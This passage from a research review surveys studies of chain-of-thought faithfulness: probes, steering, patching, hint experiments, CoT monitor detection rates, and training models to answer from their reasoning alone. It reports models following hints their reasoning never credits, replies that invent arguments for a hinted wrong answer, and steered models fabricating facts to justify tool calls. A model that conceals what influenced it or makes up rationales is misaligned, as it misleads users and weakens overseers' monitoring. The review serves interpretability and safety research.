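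A reasoning model's decision can also be predicted early, at least when the decision is simple. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B decide whether to call a tool, such as a weather service. Before the first reasoning token, a probe predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks. The AUC fell about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. The decision decoded before the reasoning matched the one decoded at its end more than 80% of the time. Since there were only two possible decisions, the reasoning could still have changed a fair number of them.

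### Whether the model uses the early answer

A model may not use an answer that can be decoded from inside it to produce its final answer. Zahedi and colleagues found a clear case of readable but unused information in a short factual prompt without any written reasoning. Gemma-3-4B-it had to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and they used the Jacobian lens to find "Texas" at both the word "Dallas" and the last word of the prompt.

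They then edited the hidden states at "Dallas", removing the part that the lens reads as "Texas" and adding a part that it reads as "California". The model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". Across 40 such pairs of U.S. states, this edit produced the new state's capital 92% of the time. The same edit at the last word worked at most 8% of the time. "Texas" was readable there, but the model was not using it to find the capital. Zahedi and colleagues made no such edits to the answers they found before step-by-step reasoning, so the model might not be using those answers either.

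Cox and colleagues used steering to test whether early answers have an effect. They took the average hidden state before the reasoning in runs that ended in "yes" and subtracted the average for runs that ended in "no". They added a multiple of this difference to the hidden states while the model wrote. For every model and task, pushing towards the wrong answer changed the model's answer more often than an equally large push in a random, unrelated direction.

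The text that came with these wrong answers fell into two main patterns, which correspond to the two paths from question to answer. Sometimes the model made up a premise, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball, and drew the conclusion that followed, so the push worked at least partly through the reasoning text. In other cases the model wrote true premises and gave an answer that did not follow from them, which suggests that the push acted through the direct path. But the researchers kept pushing while the model wrote the answer, so they may simply have made the word "yes" or "no" more likely. They acknowledge this and suggest that future tests stop the push before the answer.

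Their experiments on the text also count against the idea that the model is committed to its early answer. When they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they supplied misleading reasoning instead, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms, one of the two tasks where the probes were almost perfect. The models had an answer before they wrote anything and did not need the reasoning to reach it, but they usually changed it when the text supported a different one. The reasoning can therefore override the early answer, so it is far from completely bypassed.

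Esakkiraja and colleagues steered the decision to call a tool in the same way. At the strongest setting, these shares of decisions changed:

| Model and benchmark | From tool to no tool | From no tool to tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Steering along a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions. In one example where steering did change the decision, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it could not play music. With steering, it still noted this problem in its reasoning, but then concluded that the right action was to set the volume to 100.

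Two language models judged how the text had changed. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, they agreed on 58 cases in which steering had added a tool call. They found that Qwen3-4B had invented facts or intentions to support the call in 53 of these cases and had dismissed a stated obstacle in the other 5. A person reading such text would see an argument for the decision but no sign that steering had caused it.

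The push may still have worked partly by changing what the model wrote. With reasoning off, the same push added a tool call in only 29% of cases, against 62% with reasoning on. If the early decision directly determined the action, reasoning should have made little difference. However, the researchers also applied the push at many more positions when reasoning was on, which may also have contributed to the gap.

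### Attention to the question and to the reasoning

Researchers can also measure attention from the answer position. The weights it places on all the positions it can read add up to 100%, so a researcher can total the shares on the question and on the reasoning.

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) measured attention in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. On 15 GSM8K word problems, an average of 71% of the final answer token's attention went to the question and 29% to the reasoning.

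These figures do not measure the direct and mediated paths. As Zahedi and colleagues explain, a position's contribution depends on its attention weight multiplied by the length of the vector it passes on, so a position with a high weight and a short vector contributes little. Attention to the reasoning can also bring in information about the question that is held in the hidden states there. A small share of attention may be enough if the model needs only one number from the text.

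To find out whether attention responds to what the reasoning says, Basu and Chakraborty repeated their measurements with the sentences in random order. They took a large difference between the original and the shuffled text, 7 percentage points or more, as a sign that the model was processing the content. These are the differences for three models on five tasks, with 50 questions per task:

| Model | Difference between original and shuffled text |
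|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3–19 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 5–15 points |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0–6 points |

The two larger models passed the threshold on four of the five tasks, and the smallest passed it on none. The 7-billion-parameter model appears in the paper's table as just "DeepSeek-R1", but it is much smaller than the model Boppana and colleagues studied. Basu and Chakraborty also use this table to argue that the 29% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model is mostly a response to position. However, that model is not one of the three in the table, and the result for its closest relative there is evidence against their argument.

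Their results for Qwen3-0.6B show that attention and causal effect can diverge widely. On GSM8K, shuffling the sentences did not change the model's attention, but they report that deleting a single step changed its answer 55% of the time.

They also applied the logit lens to the 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that its top prediction stopped changing at layer 7 of 28. They took this as a sign that the model had fixed its answer before the reasoning could influence it. But the answer position can attend to the whole reasoning from the first layer on, so a prediction that settles by layer 7 could already reflect the reasoning.

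### Replacing the hidden states of the reasoning

Activation patching tests causal effect more directly. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies hidden states from one run into the same places in the other, and checks whether the output changes. In the Dallas example, copying the state at "Dallas" from a run about Oakland changed the answer at any layer up to 24 and had no effect from layer 25. Copying the state at the last word changed the answer only from layer 25 onward. The information had moved from "Dallas" to the last word at around that layer.

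Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, used patching to measure how much an answer depends on the reasoning. They ran the model with and without reasoning. In the run with reasoning, they replaced the hidden states at the reasoning positions with states from the other run, and recorded how far the log-probability of a fixed reference answer fell. Call this fall D. They then did the same to an equal number of random positions outside the reasoning, which gives a control fall, D₀. Their index of CoT-mediated influence (CMI) is

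CMI = (D − D₀) / (D + D₀)

with negative values counted as zero. They call 1 − CMI the bypass score.

If D is 3 and D₀ is 1, the CMI is 0.5. If both are 3, the CMI is zero and the bypass score is 1, even though replacing the reasoning did as much damage as in the first case. The random positions are mostly in the question, so a model that relies heavily on both the question and its reasoning will look as if it ignores its reasoning. A model with a low CMI may therefore still rely partly on its reasoning. A high CMI doesn't prove that the words mattered, either, because patching also removes any information about the question that the hidden states carried.

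Sathyanarayanan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on eight prompts. Averaged over all layers, both factual questions scored 0, three arithmetic problems scored between 0 and 0.125, and three logic problems scored 0, 0.367 and 0.564. This order matches the contrast between recall and multi-step tasks in the probe studies. But averaging hid some high scores. When the researchers looked at separate groups of layers, two of the arithmetic problems and two of the logic problems reached the maximum of 1 in at least one group.

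Eight prompts are too few to support the paper's claim that bypass is the dominant pattern. The paper's text also reports a mean CMI of 0.166 and a maximum of 0.375, but the scores in its table average 0.142 and reach 0.564. Even the most likely reference answer started with a probability of about 1 in 200,000, assuming natural logarithms, so the index measures changes in the probability of wordings that the model would almost never have produced.

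### Confidence after a corrupted step

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* measures the effect of each step on the model's confidence. After corrupting a step and cutting the rest of the text, the researchers look at the logits, which are the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. They take the gap between the correct answer's logit and the highest competing one, and divide it by a constant for each model so that they can compare models. If L is this margin with the original reasoning and L′ the margin after the corruption, the normalized logit difference decay is

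NLDD = 100 × (L − L′) / |L|

A margin that falls from 4 to 1 gives an NLDD of 75. Zero means the corruption did not change the margin, and a negative value means it made the model more confident in the correct answer.

| Model | Word problems (GSM8K) | Logic puzzles (PrOntoQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | 20.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 96.1 | 84.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 61.5 | −52.5 |

All three models got at least 99% of these questions right, so accuracy alone would not have distinguished them. Gemma's score of −52.5 on the logic questions shows that the reasoning text had a considerable effect, even if the model would have been more confident without it. If the model had ignored the text completely, its score would have been zero. The researchers nevertheless describe these results as bypass, with the reasoning serving only as a rationalisation.

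They also report a "reasoning horizon" at 70–85% of the text, after which further steps contribute little. They define it as the step where corruption does the most damage, but in their table it ranges from 63% to 100%, depending on the model and task. For Llama and DeepSeek-Coder on the logic puzzles, it is the last step, so no steps follow it. They point out that a low score late in the text can also mean that the earlier steps were already enough to determine the answer. In that case, the model still used its reasoning.

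In the same study, another model seems to have information that it doesn't use. Gemma-2-9B had to say which closing bracket comes next in a sequence. A probe recovered the number of open brackets from its hidden states with 82% accuracy, yet the model got none of the answers right. This example is less clear-cut than "Texas" because the number of open brackets isn't enough to determine which kind comes next, so the model could have used the number and still failed.

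### When the intervention changes the mechanism

Steering and patching put a network into states it might never reach by itself, where it may behave in ways it normally would not. In Cox and colleagues' experiments, strong steering in random directions changed up to about half of the answers, the rate expected if a model is guessing on yes-or-no questions. Stronger steering also produced more responses without a recognisable answer. Random steering affected the two largest models less, which makes their results easier to interpret. On the one reasoning model they tried, steering in any direction seldom changed the answer. The model's early answer may have had little influence, or the method may not suit such models.

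Damaging the reasoning can also make the model use the direct path, as in nostalgebraist's Paris example, so the experiment may cause the bypass it detects. Basu and Chakraborty's proof that deleting steps measures causal effect explicitly relies on a related assumption, that the model treats the shortened text as genuine reasoning and does not compensate for the missing steps.

Probes and lenses avoid this problem because they leave the run unchanged, but alone they cannot show that the model uses what they find. Small, targeted edits are a compromise. When Zahedi and colleagues swapped one country or product for another in simple factual questions, they changed the hidden state by only 1–5% of its length. The model gave the new answer for 73% of the country pairs and 45% of the product pairs, and otherwise kept its original answer. None of these studies has made an equally small edit to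 an answer that was present before the reasoning and then followed the effect to the end of the text.

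## Experiments that change the question: hints and influences that go unmentioned

Cutting the reasoning text or patching hidden states can make a model behave in ways it otherwise would not. In another kind of experiment, the researcher adds or removes one item in the question Q and lets the model write new reasoning C, which she does not edit. She then checks whether the answer A changes and whether C cites the item as an influence.

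### How a hint experiment works

The item is usually a hint that names a wrong answer. In the pens example, the researcher first asks the question without a hint, and the model answers 41. She then adds "A maths professor believes the answer is 43" and asks again. If the model now answers 43, she counts the hint as an influence and reads the new reasoning. In it, the model may write that the professor is probably right, or it may give a calculation that ends in 43 without mentioning the professor.

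Because the model writes new reasoning each time, the experiment measures the hint's total effect, both directly on the answer and through the reasoning. A hint that the reasoning never mentions may therefore still have affected the answer through it. Barez and colleagues describe such a case from work by Lindsey and colleagues, in which a model was given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote what looked like an ordinary calculation, with the intermediate value 0.8, which leads to 4. Measurements inside the network showed that it had worked backwards from the hint to get 0.8.

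Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the right answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter on new questions, and their reasoning never mentioned the pattern. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Chen and colleagues (2025) gave hints to two reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

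### Recent rates of acknowledgement

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with the same six kinds of hint on 498 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA-Diamond. Every hint pointed to a wrong option. Young counted a hint as an influence only if the model switched to that option, which happened in 10,276 of 35,856 runs. Young then used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint; a bare mention did not count.

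By this standard, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size. It also depended on the kind of hint:

| What the hint said | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
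| Tags in the prompt list this as the answer key | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The sixth kind of hint moved the wrong option to position A. It changed too few answers for a useful comparison.

DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice the figure from 2025. Young suggests that the difference comes from his more explicit wording, a broader standard for acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The scoring method also has a large effect. When Young used keywords and a panel of three other models instead of Claude Sonnet 4, the overall rate rose to 82.6%, and the rate for Qwen3.5-27B rose from 68.3% to 98.9%. Percentages are therefore hard to compare unless the hints and the judge are the same.

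A sentence that names the answer is also an unusually conspicuous influence. Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, tested details that a user might mention in passing, such as criticism of an airline's labour practices. They gave the reasoning of seven models to a monitor based on GPT-5 and told it exactly which detail to look for. The last column shows how often it found the influence when the model's behaviour had changed:

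| Task | Influence | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two everyday options | Passing remark against the model's usual choice | 16% |
| Rating essays, job applicants, patients and creative writing | Irrelevant detail, such as the essay's author being the grader's boss | 57% |
| Answering very hard multiple-choice questions | Examples whose right answers all share a position | 5% for six models, 75% for Grok 3 Mini |
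| Choosing a software library | Ethical concern or a colleague's preference | 93% |

The multiple-choice test is close to Turpin and colleagues' original, and six of the seven newer models still almost never mentioned the pattern. Some answers to such hard questions probably change from run to run even without the pattern, and in those cases there was no influence to mention. For the three Claude models, the monitor could read only a summary of the reasoning, which may have left out some mentions.

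On the everyday choices, the researchers also told the model to base its analysis on practical factors such as price and timing, an instruction that a developer might add to reduce bias. This removed most mentions of the influence, and detection fell from 16% to 5%, but the model switched its choice almost as often as before.

Developers now run related tests on their own models. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, presents a broad suite of three kinds of test, one of which changes the prompt. OpenAI includes results from the suite in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic describes the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 as a good reflection of what the model then does, but this is an overall judgement and can't be compared with the rate at which a model acknowledges hints.

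### Hints acknowledged in the thinking but not in the answer

After its thinking text, a reasoning model writes a reply to the user, which may contain a short explanation of its own. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the two texts separately for words connected with the hint. The data came from the same 12 models and covered 10,506 cases in which the model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested:

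| | Reply mentions hint | Reply omits hint |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinking mentions hint** | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| **Thinking omits hint** | 0.5% | 11.8% |

Models differed widely. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its thinking texts but in none of its 819 replies. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the hint in its thinking but not in its reply in only 19.6% of cases.

Many of these omissions are unremarkable because the reply was a single letter. On an anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash worked out in its thinking that A was right, noted that the answer key gave C, and replied "C". Inventing an explanation is worse than leaving out the hint. On a question about diabetes and urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1's thinking supported option B, but its reply defended the hinted option D with a physiological argument that appears nowhere in the thinking. The reply would have misled a user who saw nothing else, though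 a monitor that could read the thinking could have found the hint there.

The 55.4% may be too high because the keyword list includes common words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can easily turn up by chance in a text of several thousand tokens. Keyword matching also can't distinguish a mention from an acknowledgement of influence, since a model can note a professor's opinion and then argue for the same answer on other grounds. For the professor hint, a keyword appeared in the thinking in 97.5% of cases, but in *Lie to Me* the judge found that the reasoning depended on the professor in only 53.9%.

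### Four levels of necessity

Models can often follow a hint without writing out any reasoning. Emmons and colleagues (2025) argue that failures to mention an influence occur in tasks where the reasoning is unnecessary and only rationalises an answer the model has already computed.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this view in October 2026. They argue that dividing tasks into those that need reasoning and those that don't is too coarse, because a model may need its reasoning for one part of a task and not for another. They distinguish four levels, illustrated here with a model that diagnoses a patient from laboratory values and personal details such as age:

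- **Level 0:** The reasoning need not be necessary. The model may be able to make the diagnosis at once.
- **Level 1:** The reasoning is necessary to reach the answer. The model may need it to convert laboratory values into familiar units, for example, but could still take age into account separately, in the one forward pass that produces the answer.
- **Level 2:** The reasoning is also necessary to process the item in question. Age might slightly bias many of the written steps, so that the model cannot apply its influence separately at the end.
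- **Level 3.m:** Processing the item takes at least *m* consecutive forward passes devoted mainly to that item. The model would have to work on the patient's age for a stretch of its reasoning.

Each level includes the requirements of the ones before it. Emmons and colleagues found almost perfect monitorability, and Bürger and colleagues think they very likely tested Level 3.m. Bürger and colleagues expect reasoning to be monitorable at that level if *m* is large enough and training has not taught the model to obscure its text.

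Duzan and Cooper Stickland replaced a single fact about an airline with a chain of facts scattered through the prompt: one company operates the airline, another handles its baggage, and that second company was fined for withholding pay. Most of the models needed their reasoning to connect six links. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 needed it only for longer chains, so the researchers gave them fifteen links. Requiring several steps raised the monitor's detection rate on everyday choices from 12% to 51%, though it still missed about half of the cases. Detection rose from 6% to 76% for Opus 4.5, but only from 31% to 33% for Grok 3 Mini.

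### Measuring influence when the answer needs reasoning

To test Level 1, Bürger and colleagues needed tasks that a model could not solve at once or by a lucky guess, and in which a single item noticeably affected the answer. They used three datasets:

- **Thyroid Disease:** choose one of 10 diagnoses from 22 items in real patient records from the 1980s.
- **DDXPlus Medical:** choose one of 48 conditions from a synthetic patient's age, sex and interview answers.
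- **Olympic Athletes:** choose one of 14 sports from eight facts about an athlete, such as height and country.

They also included ordinary multiple-choice questions with hints, to compare with earlier work. The models were Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-4-E4B and Gemma-4-31B, and the main results are for Qwen3-8B.

To test whether the reasoning was necessary, the researchers made the model begin its response with "The final answer is:" and measured the probability it gave to the correct answer. If this was below 0.01, they counted the reasoning as necessary, because the model could hardly have been rationalising an answer it would almost never have given before reasoning. The test shows that the model depends on its reasoning in practice, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the depth to answer directly.

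They then removed one item at a time from the question and sampled up to 2,000 reasoning texts under each condition. Let p₁ be the share of correct answers with the item present and p₀ the share with it removed. The total effect of the item is p₁ − p₀. Dividing it by p₁ gives what epidemiologists call the excess fraction:

R = max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Suppose a model always makes the right diagnosis when a certain laboratory value is present, but only half the time when it is missing. Then R = (1 − 0.5) / 1 = 0.5, so the value influenced at least half of the correct answers. The true share could be as high as 100%, because the model might use the value whenever it is available, even for diagnoses it could have made from other evidence. The calculation assumes that adding the value does not make the model more likely to reach the right answer for reasons unrelated to the value.

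R describes a set of answers as a whole, so we can't use it to tell which ones the item influenced. Models sample their words at random, so two runs can end differently even when the item made no difference. Even a model that always picks its most probable token may write different text after an irrelevant change to the prompt. Hint experiments that compare one run with one other run, as Young's do, may therefore count some chance changes as influence.

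Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged whether each reasoning text credited the item. To credit the patient's sex, for example, a text had to use it to support or reject a diagnosis. Opening with "a 61-year-old male" did not count. Bürger and colleagues took the share of correct answers whose reasoning credited the item, divided it by R, and capped the result at 1. If R is 0.20 and 5% of the texts credit the item, the score is 0.25. They calculated scores only for items with a total effect above 0.08, and required more than five such cases in a diagnosis or sport.

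On the thyroid task, two items had scores close to zero even when the reasoning was necessary, and the reasoning almost never credited either of them. One was the patient's sex, which influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses. This corresponds to an R of 0.19, which would result, for example, if the model were right 500 times in 1,000 with the patient's sex stated and 405 times without it. The other was "query on thyroxine", which records whether there is a question about the patient's use of thyroxine, a thyroid hormone. It influenced at least 24% of the correct diagnoses.

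Age and sex also scored well below 1 on DDXPlus. A family history of anaemia and the host city in the Olympic task scored below 1, but these differences were not statistically significant.

On the multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-8B did not need its reasoning to give the hinted answer, as Emmons and colleagues' view would predict. But Qwen3-4B and Gemma-4-E4B each followed some hints only when they reasoned, and their reasoning credited those hints less often than it should have. In those cases the models could not have been rationalising answers they already had, so rationalisation may not fully explain the older hint results either.

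Judging errors probably don't explain the near-zero scores. The judge's labels matched human labels 93–95% of the time, and the researchers found no errors when they checked ten texts for each failure. They also counted doubtful cases as credited, which makes failures harder to find.

Other limits are more serious. All the tasks were harmless, and the largest model had 31 billion parameters, partly because the experiments took about 5,000 hours of GPU time. The study also assumes that any item with a sizeable effect is a key factor that the reasoning ought to mention, though the item might only have tipped close decisions. The score doesn't penalise a model for citing items that had no effect, so a model that cited every item as an influence would get a perfect score. Finally, removing the sentence that gives a patient's sex tests the effect of stating it, which is different from the effect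 of changing a male patient to a female one.

### Whether the influence passed through the reasoning

A model can rely on its reasoning to reach an answer and still take the patient's sex directly from the question. To check for this, Bürger and colleagues measured the direct effect of the two thyroid items, using 13 patients for sex and 14 for the thyroxine query. All the patients had compensated hypothyroidism, in which thyroid-stimulating hormone is high but thyroid hormone levels are still normal.

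For each patient, they took 1,000 reasoning texts that Qwen3-8B had written without the item. They interrupted each text at 20 points, made the model answer, and found the earliest point after which its leading answer no longer changed. Before that point, the model had not finished the necessary work. By the end, the text usually stated an answer that the model could copy.

At the chosen point, they put the item back into the question but kept the reasoning text and its hidden states as they were. Only the last position before the answer could attend to the restored item, so any change in the answer had to come from the forward pass at that position. On average, the direct effect was about 7% of the total effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine query.

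Freezing the hidden states excludes any influence carried by those states but not by the words. When the researchers froze only the words, the direct effect was about 8% of the total for sex and 22% for the thyroxine query. These figures better measure all the influence that bypasses the text.

Most of the influence therefore seems to have passed through what the model wrote, although the text did not mention it. This conclusion comes partly from subtracting the direct effect from the total, but direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total. A more direct test would take reasoning written with the item present and insert it into runs without the item, as Paul and colleagues did with their questions about gods. Still, a direct effect of 8% or 22% leaves much of the influence unexplained.

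Two of the published reasoning texts, both about the same 61-year-old man, suggest how a patient's sex could affect the reasoning without being mentioned as a reason. When his sex is stated, the text describes his level of the hormone T4 as normal and correctly concludes that he has compensated hypothyroidism. When his sex is removed, the text describes the same level as "a bit low" and concludes that he has primary hypothyroidism. Each text is a single sample, so the difference may be due to chance. A third text, with his sex stated but his age removed, also describes the level as "a bit low".

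Bürger and colleagues suggest that the model may apply different normal ranges to men and women without saying so. The item might also slightly bias many steps, or the model might reason about it without writing that reasoning down. They did not test which explanation is right.

Whatever the mechanism, this kind of unfaithfulness would remain even if a model had to answer from its reasoning text alone, without direct access to the question. The patient's sex could still affect whether the model wrote "normal" or "a bit low", and the diagnosis would follow from those words. The text would be complete in the sense used by Jia and colleagues, but the reader would not learn that the patient's sex had mattered.

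Closing the path would prevent a different failure, Jia and colleagues' main example, in which a misleading hint changes the answer while the reasoning stays almost the same and never mentions the hint. With the path closed, the hint could change the answer only by changing the reasoning. A monitor reading one chain of thought might still miss that change, but a researcher could look for it by comparing many written with and without the hint.

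## Training a model to answer from the reasoning alone

The most direct way to make a model answer from its reasoning alone is to remove the question before it answers. This changes p(A | Q, C) to p(A | C). Two methods from 2023 did this partially, using only prompts. Viteri and colleagues later trained models with the question fully removed.

### A program that computes the answer

In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) used an ordinary interpreter instead of the language model for the final step. The model translates the question into a mix of English comments and code, and the interpreter runs the code to get the answer. For the pens example, the model might write `in_boxes = 3 * 12` and then `total = in_boxes + 5`.

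The interpreter isn't given the question, so the answer depends only on the code. If the model wrote 16 instead of 12, the result would be 53 no matter how many pens the question mentioned. Lyu and colleagues used Python for maths problems and other formal languages for logic and planning.

With OpenAI's Codex as the translator, the method beat ordinary chain of thought on nine of ten datasets. These are five of the ten:

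| Task | Ordinary chain of thought | Code run by an interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 63.3% | 72.3% |
| Working out dates | 59.9% | 81.6% |
| Family relationships (CLUTRR) | 48.5% | 58.9% |
| Planning for a household robot | 86.4% | 89.3% |
| Yes-or-no questions (StrategyQA) | 72.5% | 63.0% |

StrategyQA asks questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. They are hard mostly because they require recalling facts, which an interpreter can't help with. Codex also had to write in Datalog, a logic language it had probably rarely seen in training. On the questions that only ordinary chain of thought got right, 29% of the failures involved syntax errors.

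When Codex had to state the answer after its own code, without an interpreter, its accuracy on GSM8K fell by 50.8 points, to 21.5%. It scored 19.6% with no reasoning text. Code lists the operations without carrying them out, so Codex probably still had to do most of the arithmetic in the few forward passes that produced the answer.

The model that writes the code receives the question, and anything that influences the code can influence the answer. Lyu and colleagues guarantee only that the answer follows from the code, and they describe the translation stage as opaque. In one of their examples, the question is whether an apple would sink in water. The language model supplies the densities, 0.75 for the apple and 1 for water, and the program only compares them. If the question had already led the model toward "no", it could generate densities that produce that answer.

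A right answer can also come from bad reasoning. Lyu and colleagues asked crowd workers to check the reasoning behind correct answers. The workers accepted more than 90% of the reasoning on maths problems but only 67% on StrategyQA. One correct StrategyQA answer, about Karachi and Alexander the Great, relied on the false statement that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India.

### Subquestions in separate contexts

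*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) instead hides the original question while the model answers subquestions. For example, when asked whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, the model first writes two subquestions, one about when each band formed. It answers each in a fresh context that doesn't contain the original question. It can then write further subquestions that use those answers. Finally, it receives the original question again, along with all the subquestions and their answers, and answers it.

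The direct path therefore stays open at the last step, but the method restricts the question's influence on the reasoning. If the user adds "I think the answer is no", the remark cannot affect the date the model gives for Paramore unless a subquestion repeats it.

The researchers tested a model with the same base as Claude 1.3 on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. To separate the effect of the format from the effect of the fresh contexts, they also had the model write and answer subquestions in a single context:

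| Measure | Ordinary chain of thought | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers changed by a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the text short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

With worked examples in the prompt but no reasoning, the model scored 79.7%. Answering subquestions in separate contexts kept only a third of the gain from ordinary reasoning, 2.1 points out of 6.3. Some subquestions made no sense outside their original context, and the model sometimes repeated them without getting an answer.

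Having the model write subquestions in one context tripled the effect of planted mistakes, but it also made the model more susceptible to the user's suggestion. That suggestion may already have shaped the text the model wrote.

In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) point out that a hidden influence can also affect which subquestions a model asks, or which program it writes. They illustrate hidden influence with an earlier experiment on hiring a nurse, in which GPT-3.5 preferred a 26-year-old woman to a 54-year-old man in 74% of trials. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70%. Its explanations never gave gender as a reason, citing the younger candidate's problem-solving skills in one case and the older candidate's experience in the other. A model could carry the same preference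 into its subquestions by asking about skills in the first case and experience in the second.

Luo and colleagues repeated the decomposition method on three newer models, using questions designed to bring out social biases. They measured the correlation between each detail's effect on the answer and how often explanations credited it. With decomposition, the correlation rose from 0.78 to 0.83 for Qwen3.5-9B, from 0.73 to 0.78 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 0.62 to 0.72 for Gemma-4-12B, but each increase was within the margin of error.

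In the paper's own method, the model answers once, a second model removes from the question every detail that the first didn't credit in its explanation, and the first model answers the shortened question from scratch. This reduced the number of hidden influences from 12 to 6 for Qwen3.5-27B, while decomposition did not reduce it. The paper's method didn't lower the number for Qwen3.5-9B, which credited different details in its explanations from one run to the next.

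### The Markovian restriction

These methods leave the model's weights alone, so the model has no chance to learn how to write a text that it can answer from. Viteri and colleagues trained for exactly that. They define a Markovian language model by five components:

- **Observations:** the texts the model reads or predicts, such as a question and its answer.
- **States:** reasoning texts up to a fixed length.
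- **Update function:** reads the latest observation and the current state, and gives a probability for each possible next state.
- **Policy:** predicts the next observation from the state alone.
- **Initial state:** the prompt from which the first reasoning text starts.

The name comes from probability theory, where the future of a Markov process depends on its past only through its present state. The definition allows for a long series of observations, with the model rewriting its state after each one, but most of the experiments use only two, a question Q and an answer A. The initial state is an instruction to work through a problem in a given number of tokens. The update function takes this instruction and Q and produces the reasoning C, and the policy predicts A from C. The same transformer is used for both, with different input.

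To calculate p(A | C), researchers run the transformer again on a text that contains the reasoning and the answer but not the question. This recomputes the hidden states at the reasoning positions, so they contain no information about the question beyond what the reasoning text conveys. Researchers can also leave the question in place and block access to it with an attention mask.

The software enforces this restriction by removing the question from the model's input. The weights don't enforce it, so if someone puts the question back, the trained model can again answer directly from it. Viteri and colleagues always tested their Markovian models with the question removed.

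### The reward and its gradient

Training rewards a reasoning text for making the correct answer likely:

R = ln p(A | C) − ln p₀(A | C₀)

Here A is the correct answer from the dataset, p₀ is a frozen copy of the original model, and C₀ is the reasoning the frozen copy wrote for the same question. If the model in training gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 after reading its own reasoning, and the frozen copy gives that answer 0.1, the reward is ln 0.8 − ln 0.1, or about 2.08.

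Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation, which calculates how a tiny change in each weight would change the score. This doesn't work when the model samples a word, because a tiny change in a weight slightly alters the probabilities, but the sampled word either stays the same or switches to another. Backpropagation then has no gradual change to trace from the answer back through the text. Viteri and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning, which samples several texts and makes the successful ones more likely.

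The expected reward is the sum, over all possible texts, of p(C | Q) times R. A change in the weights alters both factors, so the product rule gives two terms:

∇E[R] = E[R × ∇ln p(C | Q) + ∇R]

The first term improves the model's writing by raising the probability of texts that earned a high reward. The second improves its reading by raising the probability of the correct answer given the texts it has just written. Ordinary backpropagation is enough to compute the second term because the texts are already fixed. In most reinforcement learning, the reward does not depend on the model's weights, so only the first term appears.

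A penalty discourages the model from drifting into strange language. It is 0.1 times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution over reasoning texts has moved from the frozen copy's. Each round of training then goes as follows:

1. Pick one question and its correct answer.
2. Sample several reasoning texts from the model in training and one from the frozen copy.
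3. Remove the question and compute the log-probability of the correct answer after each text.
4. Subtract the frozen copy's score from the others. Then subtract the average of the results and divide by their standard deviation.
5. Update the weights using both gradient terms and the KL penalty.

Suppose the model writes two texts. The correct answer has a probability of 0.8 given the first text, 0.2 given the second, and 0.1 given the frozen copy's text. The rewards are 2.08 and 0.69, which step 4 turns into +1 and −1. The update makes the first text more likely and the second less likely.

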